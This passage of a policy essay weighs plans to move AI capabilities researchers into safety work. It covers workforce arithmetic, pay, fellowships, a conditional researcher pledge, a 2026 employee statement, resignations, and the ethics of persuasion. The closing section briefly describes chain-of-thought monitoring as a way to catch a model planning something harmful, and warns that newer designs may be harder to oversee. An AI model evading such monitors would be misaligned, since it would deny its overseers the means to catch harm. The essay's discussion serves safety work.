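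They also feared that explaining AI's power to thousands of people would encourage the reckless among them to race for it. That worry is now dated, since presidents discuss the race in public.

### What moving 100 people would change

The critics' most useful objection was arithmetical. They assumed that each doubling of the number of people in a field produces the same progress, so growing from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 helps as much as growing from 10,000 to 20,000. A field that grows from a people to b people doubles log₂(b/a) times.

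If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and 100 switch from capabilities to safety, the safety workforce grows by 0.14 doublings and the capabilities workforce shrinks by only 0.015. If a doubling of the workforce is worth the same in both fields, nine-tenths of the benefit comes from the extra safety work, and recruiting 100 people from physics or mathematics would do nearly as much good.

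Supporters answered that fewer than 1,000 people at a few companies and universities produce most of the progress in general-purpose AI. Taking 100 people out of a group that small removes 0.15 doublings, ten times as much.

| People who drive capabilities research | Gain to safety | Loss to capabilities | Benefit compared with recruiting 100 outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 doublings | 0.015 doublings | 1.1 times |
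| 1,000 | 0.14 doublings | 0.15 doublings | 2.1 times |

If the larger number is right, safety organisations should recruit whoever would be best at safety research, wherever they work now. If the smaller one is right, they should make a special effort to recruit staff from the frontier developers, who would also be easier to reach. Ten hours of conversation with each of 1,000 people would take one person about five years, while the same for 300,000 researchers and engineers would take 1,500 years.

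The example overstates the benefit of recruitment by treating a newcomer as equal to an experienced safety researcher. Someone who needs a year of training adds little during that year and takes up other people's time. No one has measured whether a doubling is worth the same in both fields.

### How many researchers there are

Counts of AI workers depend heavily on whom they include. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that existing measures often lump together AI jobs that require very different skills.

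Authorship at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is a common yardstick for the size of the wider field. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counted 25,677 authors on the papers accepted for 2025. The best-known figure for safety staff inside companies comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at four leading companies, or 3.4% of their staff.

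| Group | Size | Main weakness of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI safety organisations, 2025 | About 1,100, including 600 in technical research | Leaves out many academics and company staff who do similar work |
| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, March 2026 | About 373 of more than 11,000 employees | No stated definition of a safety job |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025 | 25,677 | Includes some safety researchers and leaves out engineers who do not publish |

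With 600 technical safety researchers and 25,677 people in the wider field, moving 100 people into safety adds 0.22 doublings to the safety workforce and removes less than 0.006 from the capabilities workforce. On this count, there is almost no case for targeting capabilities researchers in particular. But most conference authors do not help build frontier models, so the smaller group of people who do may still be the right one for estimating how much a departure slows frontier development.

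Published work is another possible measure. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* estimates what share of the output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerns safety, and finds that OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests. But the comparison uses an index of papers for DeepMind and website posts for the other two. Companies also have good reason to publish safety results while withholding research that makes their models better.

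The four companies had few safety staff, so Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 of its own employees in November made a large difference. If Olson's count was about right, and if security and monitoring count as safety work, it increased the companies' combined safety staff by over a quarter. The transferred employees stayed at Anthropic and kept their shares.

### Pay and prestige

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer for a non-profit gives up a lot of pay. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* put Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers, a senior grade, at $350,000 to $850,000. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) calculated that the company spent about $322,000 per employee in one quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. Matching that average for 100 people would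 cost a non-profit about $129 million a year.

Equity also gives employees a reason to stay at a company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper at the end of June, and that holders could exercise only about half of them by then. The rest depended on conditions, which at most technology companies include staying in the job.

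At the low end of the pay scale, MATS (2026), a non-profit that trains safety researchers, offered fellows $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 programme, plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 over a full year, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026). Comparing these training stipends with senior salaries exaggerates the gap, but a senior researcher who retrained through such a programme would take a large pay cut.

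The divide between companies and non-profits is probably bigger than the one between capabilities and safety. Safety researchers at Anthropic can also hold Anthropic shares. Researchers can therefore move into safety at little financial cost if they stay with the same employer, but they keep a financial interest in the company's growth.

Prestige might draw researchers into safety work where money cannot. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argued that public criticism of the companies works partly because they fear their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. That supports the idea that reputation influences where researchers go. However, an industry can lose much of its appeal to young people and still grow. American students turned away from petroleum engineering after the oil price collapsed in 2014, yet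 American oil production reached a record in 2023.

Discussion of the original plan also produced a better idea: preparing for moments when researchers would be unusually willing to listen, such as after an accident. The July break-in was such a moment. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His resignation slows his old team a little but does not by itself add anyone to safety research. The July employee statement suggests that many company researchers already accept the warnings and still build the models. Better arguments about the danger will not help much with these researchers, who need an acceptable job to move to or some assurance that colleagues will stop when they do.

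### Places for newcomers

In 2022, when critics said that safety research could not absorb many people, one of the main training programmes accepted roughly 30 of 500 applicants and another accepted roughly 40 of 200. Would-be researchers waited months for a mentor and sometimes lost interest.

MATS, which pairs each fellow with an established researcher for about three months, now has more places. Its *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as MATS used, so a lack of willing mentors was not the only limit on the programme's size. It has since moved to three cohorts a year.

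If every cohort were as large as the summer one, MATS would train 360 people a year. About 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. At that rate, 270 of the 360 would become safety researchers, nearly half as many as the whole technical safety field had in 2025. Some of them would have entered the field without MATS. Even at that size, the programme would take about 28 years to retrain 10,000 capabilities researchers.

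*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists many other programmes, several of them for people changing careers. Most run once or twice a year and have short application periods. The fellowships mainly suit people near the start of a research career, and someone with ten years' experience training frontier models does not need a course in machine learning. Two recent additions suit experienced people better. The Anthropic Residency takes established technical leaders for six weeks to six months, and the M3 fellowship pays senior security professionals to switch.

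Getting into safety work remains hard. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, written after months of mostly unsuccessful applications, examines the projects offered by MATS and three similar programmes. One applicant's experience is weak evidence about the whole field, but critics were right that if recruiters persuade people faster than the field can employ them, there will be disappointed applicants, some of whom will go back to capabilities work.

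### Refilled posts and shared work

When a researcher leaves, the company hires somebody else. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026. At that rate, more than 200 people a month, it could replace 100 people in about two weeks. If it filled 80 of the 100 posts with equally good researchers, the loss to capabilities in the small-group example would fall from 0.15 doublings to 0.03.

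The people hired to replace researchers who move to safety work would probably be less good. Companies pay senior researchers so much because few people can do the work, and Anthropic's prospectus describes the competition for qualified staff as exceptionally intense. Departures therefore matter most among the few people who are hardest to replace, who also have the most shares to lose.

In the discussion of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a reader asked whether researchers worried about AI risk, by refusing safety jobs at leading companies, only leave those jobs to people who are less capable or less worried. The reply was that it depends on what the job involves. In other industries, engineers make a machine safe by first deciding what it is for and who will use it. People who did that at an AI company would be useful, but its leaders want a general-purpose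 system and would probably not let them.

Some work also serves both fields. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly, came largely out of safety research and helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Anthropic's fellowship offers reinforcement learning and the engineering of large training systems alongside AI safety, so it may better prepare fellows for either career.

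The net benefit of recruiting safety researchers depends on how much their work also advances capabilities. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety, 1,000 drive capabilities, and each safety researcher adds a fifth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Recruiting 100 people from outside both fields into safety then adds 0.14 doublings to safety research effort and 0.03 to capabilities effort. If a doubling of capabilities effort does as much harm as a doubling of safety effort does good, the harm cancels the benefit only when a safety researcher advances capabilities as much as a capabilities researcher does. The break-even point is lower if extra capability does far more harm than extra safety research does good.

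### Buying time

Some safety researchers think they should concentrate on delaying powerful AI, because a delay gives everyone in the field more time. If n years remain, one researcher can do n years of safety work. If the same person instead delays powerful AI by m years, and p people work on safety, the field gains m × p years of work. Delay is the better choice when m × p is greater than n. With three years left and 1,000 safety researchers, a delay of about 26 hours would be enough.

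The same formula applies to a capabilities researcher who quits. Suppose 1,000 people drive capabilities and progress is proportional to their number. Losing one of them delays a three-year project by about a thousandth of three years, which is also 26 hours. Quitting is then worth as much as three years of safety work, and a person who quits and takes up safety research does twice as much good as a recruit from outside. If 10,000 people drive capabilities, quitting delays powerful AI by less than three hours and is worth a tenth as much. These results match the calculation with doublings and depend on the same unknown, the number of people who drive capabilities.

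A researcher's resignation may delay AI development very little if the company refills the post or a rival company is close behind. The formula also treats delay and research as separate choices, though each can help the other. For example, a study that convincingly demonstrates a danger may lead to a slowdown that a resignation could not.

### When AI does the research

Moving researchers into safety work matters less if AI can do their work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

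The amount of research lost when people move into safety work depends on whether AI replaces researchers or multiplies what each of them can do. Suppose 1,000 people work alongside AI systems that do as much research as another 9,000 people would. If the systems can carry on alone, losing 100 people removes 1% of the work, or 0.015 doublings, the same as losing 100 people from an all-human workforce of 10,000. If each person directs a share of the systems and nobody else can take over that share, losing 100 people removes 10% of the work, or 0.15 doublings.

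The evidence so far suggests, but does not prove, that people still matter. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, a small change next to the 45-fold increase in code, so something other than writing code must be holding research back. If it is human judgement about what to try, each experienced researcher matters more than before. If it is computing power, a rule on how companies divide their compute would achieve more than a recruiting campaign. Either way, a campaign that takes ten years to change the field would probably come too late.

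### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

Governments have tried before to move a whole group of experts out of dangerous work. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped dozens of missile specialists who were about to fly to North Korea. That November, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. It began work in 1994, and a sister centre in Kyiv followed.

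The Moscow centre eventually supported more than 70,000 scientists with roughly $800 million. In 2005 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so. But the survey measured only intentions, and scientists who won grants may already have differed from those who did not. Ina Ganguli (2017) found that emergency grants from the financier George Soros more than doubled publications among scientists who narrowly qualified and made them more likely to stay in science.

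A similar American programme under the Department of Energy had worse results. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it reviewed did not claim any weapons experience, and officials at several institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists. Many scientists also worked on Western projects part-time while keeping their posts at weapons institutes. A fund for moving AI researchers could fail in the same ways, by paying people who would never have worked on capabilities or by covering costs that a developer would have paid itself. The Moscow centre also depended on politics, and it moved to Kazakhstan after Russia withdrew in 2015.

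The main difference is cost. The Moscow centre spent a little over $11,000 per scientist in total, which was enough because the scientists' employers often weren't paying them. Anthropic spends that much on an average employee in about three days. The Soviet precedent suggests that grants can keep experts out of dangerous work when their old employers cannot pay them, but it gives little reason to think that grants could draw people out of the best-paid jobs in the industry. It might become more relevant if AI companies failed or a legal limit put capabilities researchers out of work.

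### Gathering safety staff in one company

A more modest plan is to bring safety-minded researchers together at one leading developer. This is already partly happening. Huxiu's *AI安全对齐困境* (2026), a Chinese report on turmoil in company safety teams, reports that six senior safety leaders had left OpenAI in two years. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling AI smarter than people, joined Anthropic in 2024 and built a new alignment team there. Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team, later joined Anthropic too. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left OpenAI for non-profit work.

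If each doubling of a company's safety staff does equal good, splitting safety researchers evenly between companies does more good than concentrating them at one. Suppose two companies have 100 safety staff each, and 50 move from the first to the second. The second gains 0.58 doublings, while the first loses a whole one. The first can still use any results the second publishes, but outsiders cannot monitor the first company's unreleased models or argue against a rushed release. The danger may come from the least careful of the strong developers, and that developer would have the fewest people to object.

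Supporters would answer that a careful company with the best people can influence its rivals through what Amodei calls a "race to the top". But rivals have a reason to copy its practices only while they hope to hire people who care about safety. A rival that has lost its safety-minded staff could instead recruit people who do not care about safety.

A careful company also changes as it grows. At least four-fifths of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. The company tries to select for commitment. Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reported that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Amodei has reportedly worried that large payouts will make it harder to keep people who believe in the mission.

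Safety-minded staff at such a company also help it compete. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals without this. Someone who leaves a slower company to do safety research at Anthropic may make its models safer and easier to sell, and the income pays for the next generation of models.

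### Drawing researchers to one country

Some advocates of slowing AI development want the United States to attract AI researchers by admitting many more skilled immigrants, especially from China, while restricting their access to frontier models until they pass background checks. They aim to widen the American lead so that the United States could slow down later without losing it. They see current policy as self-defeating because American universities produce roughly 38,000 Chinese graduates in science and engineering a year, while the main skilled-worker categories allow only about 8,400 green cards a year for people from any one country.

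Many elite AI researchers trained in China move to the United States, but fewer do than before. The Carnegie Endowment found about 30 of them working in the United States for every US-trained elite researcher working in China, down from 46 in 2022. It counted researchers as elite if they had a paper at NeurIPS, and as trained in the country where they earned their first degree. China kept 69% of its own elite researchers, up from 57%, partly because its AI industry now offers good jobs and partly because American visa rules are tighter. By 2025 China employed 41% of elite researchers and the United States 34%, whereas the United States had led in 2022.

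The United States depends much more than China on researchers from abroad. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that only 34% of the roughly 3,500 elite researchers working in the United States had trained there, compared with 97% of the 4,100 in China. American immigration policy can therefore shift the balance considerably in either direction. These figures cover one conference and do not show how many of these researchers work on frontier models.

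If 500 of China's 4,100 researchers moved to the United States, China would lose 0.19 doublings of research effort and the United States would gain 0.19, widening the gap between them by 0.38. The same number of people worldwide would work on capabilities, probably with better equipment, and none would have moved to safety research. Advocates reply that newcomers barred from frontier work would go into neighbouring fields, but they accept that this would free American researchers to work on frontier models. More immigration might also give foreign intelligence services more chances to recruit a spy, though background checks would reduce that risk.

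Like Aschenbrenner's proposal to race first and slow down later, the plan makes the world safer only if the American government eventually uses its lead to slow down, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. China might also respond by paying its researchers more or stopping them from leaving, which would give both governments another reason to see AI as a contest.

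## Researchers acting together to slow development

A company can usually replace one researcher who quits, but it would struggle much more to replace a large group that stopped work at the same time. Researchers could therefore try to slow AI development by agreement among themselves, without waiting for their employers or governments. But they face the same collective-action problem as the companies.

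### A pledge that binds only if enough people sign

In May 2026 a forum post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed that employees of frontier AI developers promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N people at every such developer, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, made the same promise. They could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or doing only safety research at work. The proposal drew partly on the example of biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

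Organisers would first survey researchers on whether any version of the pledge would attract them. A website would then collect signers' real names, check where they worked and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A". Even if too few people signed to trigger the pledge, the public would learn how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow development.

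Suppose 200 people do most of the important research, and the pledge takes effect once 60% of them have signed. At 119 signatures, all 200 carry on working. The 120th signature obliges all 120 signers to stop, so nobody has to stop first. Until then, signers lose nothing as long as their names stay secret.

If research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, losing 120 of the 200 cuts it by 60%. A six-month stoppage would then delay the developers by 3.6 months, whereas one person stopping alone for six months would delay them by less than a day.

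When the expected number of signatures is close to the trigger of 120, small differences in willingness to sign greatly change the chance of reaching it. If each of the 200 researchers decides independently, that chance is about 9% when each is 55% likely to sign and about 94% when each is 65% likely. Real researchers would watch the running total, so a strong start could attract more signers and a weak one could discourage them.

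With a single total for the whole industry, a stoppage could begin while one company lost nobody and moved ahead. Suppose the 200 work at three companies, with 80 at the first, 70 at the second and 50 at the third. Everyone at the first and 40 people at the second could trigger the stoppage without anyone from the third. Requiring N signatures at every company prevents this, but it lets the staff of the least willing company block the pledge. One commenter estimated that companies such as xAI were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI's researchers too.

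### What could break the pledge

False signatures could trigger the pledge too early. If 30 of the 120 signers do not exist, only 90 people stop, and they have revealed their names for a smaller effect than they expected. The website could check work email addresses, but employers can monitor those accounts, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to verify signers. Real signers might also back out. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and some would use this as an excuse as the total approached 120.

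A leak would be worse, because before the trigger the website would hold a list of people prepared to stop work, which their employers would want to see. Organisers could help protect the names with a cryptographic scheme that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret among people so that, for example, any 120 of them can recover it together but 119 learn nothing. Organisers would still have to check each signer's employment before locking the names.

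Foreign researchers who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the United States. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. If a third of the 200 had temporary visas and none of them dared to sign, 90% of the other 133 would have to sign to reach 120 signatures. Researchers in China could face pressure from their government. If the pledge left them out, a six-month American stoppage could use up half or more of the American lead.

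American labour law gives signers some protection, since a company generally may not fire employees for acting together over their working conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, from November, argued that many safety demands qualify, including demands about whistleblowers, the staffing of safety teams and AI that automates researchers' own jobs. A stoppage meant to protect humanity in general probably would not qualify. An essay in the Yale Law Journal Forum, *there is no such thing as an illegal strike*, points out that the law favours strikes with economic aims over those with political ones. Employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, even when the strike is protected. The law also does not protect supervisors, who probably include some of the most important researchers.

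According to Astral Codex Ten, the legal details hardly matter, because the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and companies would not want to fire dozens of them. This argument is convincing if 120 of the 200 stop together, but much less so if 20 do. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, another forum discussion, one participant told staff considering a strike that they would simply lose their jobs, though a strike might achieve something in a year or two.

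American antitrust law exempts ordinary union activity, so staff at rival AI companies might legally be able to agree to refuse the same work when their executives could not. Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI's staff object to a model design that is harder to monitor. If Altman answered that Anthropic would build it first, they could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike as well. But the exemption does not cover workers who conspire with employers to restrict competition, and a court might not consider a strike over AI's danger to the world a labour dispute.

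If 120 of the 200 most important researchers stopped work for six months, developers could not easily replace them with new staff in that time, but might be able to replace them with AI. Suppose AI systems do as much research as another 1,800 people and can continue without human help. The stoppage would then remove only 6% of the research and delay the developers by 11 days instead of 3.6 months. The pledge's proposer accepted that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise expected employees to lose their leverage and urged them to organise now.

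No such pledge appears to have opened for signature. The proposer could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who would.

### The July 2026 statement

The largest joint action by AI researchers so far is a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees of the frontier developers published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They wrote that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the systems it produced. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

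akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of names that day and counted 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. One reader of the list compared that evening's signers with the staff numbers on LinkedIn, and thezvi published the result.

| Employer | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

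These shares are rough because the staff numbers include people in sales and administration, and Google's number appears to cover only DeepMind, although signers came from the whole company. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest. Senior signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. Almost nobody signed from xAI, although the conditional pledge would also need its staff.

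The signers disagreed about slowing development, so the list overstates how many people would stop work. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he distrusted both companies that shape their own regulation and governments with powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, objected that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

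Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the objection that the signers work for AI companies and could simply stop. This is unfair to an engineer, whose colleagues would carry on. It is a fairer criticism of Amodei, who signed and can decide what his company trains. But the signers wanted the government to do things like set up international inspections, which even a chief executive cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios.

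Others thought the signers had asked for too little, or too late. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the idea of a pause button but argued that the companies should abandon the attempt to replace human workers. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argued that the government should have intervened before companies invested billions. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted the text to mention an option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed about the danger but thought the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing.

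Staff have influenced an AI company before by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within days. The signers of the July statement made no threat, and they addressed their statement to a government that their employers also wanted to influence.

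The statement gave politicians something to cite. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reports that the congressman mentioned it on 4 August when he called for mandatory rules. The statement also made a slowdown easier to discuss inside the companies, since each signer could now see how many colleagues and competitors shared the worry. But it did not slow development by itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

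### Resignations in public

At least two of the signers, Robert O'Callahan of Google and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, have since resigned. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining. He announced his departure in early September and left the industry, two months before his shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but felt they had to win the race. He considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of the race, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether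 to build such systems. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he wanted the companies to coordinate more and suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Researchers had resigned with warnings before, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. After press reports about such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them, which helped anyone who wanted to speak out later. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying the world was "in peril". In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Neither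 departure visibly slowed development.

Coxon's resignation had more effect, probably because people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled much more easily than the head of its own alignment research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were.

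Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and rose further when the heads of the companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his pacing proposal within days of the post. The timing suggests some influence but doesn't prove it, because Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks. Campaigners at Irreplaceable also quoted Hubinger in *National Walkout to Freeze AI* to recruit people for a protest on 20 October. Coxon's departure itself probably did not slow Anthropic's research.

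### Asking safety researchers to support a ban

A year before Coxon left, Bagiński and Buteau asked researchers to speak out without resigning. Their *safety researchers should take a public stance*, published in September 2025, addressed people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer but would prefer a ban on AGI to the existing race. It urged them to say so publicly and to press their employers to allow this without retaliation.

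Company staff who replied were divided. One OpenAI employee opposed a ban because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up until the ban ended, but supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind thought a ban was politically unrealistic. The researcher argued that staff who campaigned for one could lose their influence inside the company or their permission to speak to the media, and that quiet persuasion might achieve more.

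Supporters of the call answered that politicians take researchers' silence as a sign that the race is acceptable. They thought even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. A sceptic doubted that more than 50 employees across the industry would publicly ask for a complete stop. The July statement does not show whether the sceptic was right, because its signers asked only for the option to slow down.

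Speaking out became more common in the following year, and Hubinger's statement suggests that Anthropic tolerates it. OpenAI's staff may feel less secure since the company dismissed three safety researchers in October. The public stances have given outsiders a better idea of what researchers believe, but the researchers have kept building the models.

One participant in the 2025 discussion, who worked on capabilities at Anthropic, thought a decades-long global moratorium would be much better than the existing race. The researcher stayed because Anthropic's influence seemed valuable, but would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other companies had felt the same way. Such a person could use the running totals of a conditional pledge to see whether that many people do.

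## Judging whether concentrating expertise is right

A plan to move researchers into safety work could succeed and still be wrong. Whether it is right depends on how recruiters persuade people to join, which institutions those people leave, who controls them afterwards, and how the plan treats other countries and researchers who see the dangers of AI differently.

### Persuading researchers honestly

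Supporters of the 2022 plan to recruit capabilities researchers wanted to test which arguments work. Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, ran a mild version of such a test that year by interviewing 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. In a follow-up survey some months later, about half of respondents said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The participants knew they were in a study, so the method was fair to them, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway.

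A randomised trial would show which recruiting argument is more persuasive, but not whether it is true. Suppose recruiters try an exaggerated argument on 200 researchers and an accurate one on another 200. If the exaggerated argument persuades 24 people and the accurate one persuades 16, the exaggerated one does better in the trial. Recruiters could avoid this by first asking experts who disagree about AI risk to throw out misleading arguments, then testing only the rest.

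Consent matters too. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to test how well they changed people's minds. Some were written as invented characters, including a rape victim. After protests, the team decided not to publish its results. Frontier researchers are a much smaller group who talk to one another, so a secret persuasion trial on them would probably be discovered quickly and discredit honest recruiters as well.

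Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. By that definition, a recruiter who says "I think your work is dangerous and I'd like to talk you out of it" is not being manipulative, but one who befriends a researcher at a retreat and conceals the purpose is, even if everything they say about AI is true. Appeals to prestige can be honest or manipulative. Telling researchers that colleagues admire safety work is honest if that is true, but a whispering campaign to make one engineer feel ashamed is manipulative because it exploits fear of exclusion.

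Some supporters also suggested retreats, dinners and well-known speakers. Researchers have studied similar courting in medicine. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues compared the prescriptions of about 280,000 American doctors with the meals that drug companies had bought them. Doctors who had accepted even one meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed more of the promoted drug. Doctors who already liked the drug may have been more willing to accept the meal, so the study does not prove that the meals caused the difference. Still, American law requires drug companies to report such payments. Organisers of AI safety events could voluntarily report theirs, and could also invite speakers who disagree with them.

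Money is a more open way to influence researchers than friendship, since both sides know what it pays for. A grant to retrain seems fair if the researcher can keep it after concluding that the danger is smaller than the funder thinks. If the funder would withdraw it, the funder is paying the researcher to agree.

### Who loses the experts

Companies were drawing AI experts out of public institutions long before anyone proposed doing it for safety. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of people who earned AI doctorates in North America in 2020 went into industry, up from 21% in 2004. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Gofman and Jin (2024) found that students founded fewer AI start-ups after their universities lost AI professors to companies.

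The figures for safety researchers are much rougher. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies in March 2026, and a separate estimate put the whole technical field at about 600 people in 2025. The four companies employ about 38% of technical safety researchers if the 600 includes none of those 373 staff, and about 62% if it includes all of them. Even the companies' total size is uncertain. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who had by then signed the July statement were 8% to 10% of frontier developers' staff, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That implies 14,000 to 17,000 employees, but the LinkedIn figures used earlier to compare signers imply nearly 27,000 at three companies alone.

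Governments and independent evaluators have far fewer people to lose. The British AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, making it one of the largest government teams of its kind. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the predecessor of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would cover about eight people for a year at Anthropic's 2026 cost per employee.

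Suppose a company with 400 safety staff hires 20 of a government institute's 100 researchers. If each doubling of staff is worth the same, the company gains 0.07 doublings and the institute loses 0.32. The institute's remaining staff also have to check the company that hired their colleagues. Concentrating talent therefore does the most damage when it draws from small organisations that oversee large ones, and the least when it draws from capabilities teams, which are large and can replace the people they lose.

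People also leave AI companies for non-profits and government. Paul Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, founded the non-profit where METR began, and in 2024 became head of safety at the American government's AI institute. Company experience can make someone a better inspector, provided the company lets them leave and talk about what they know.

### The OpenAI dismissals

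In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors can read this reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful. The researchers had warned colleagues that new model designs might be more capable but harder to understand or control.

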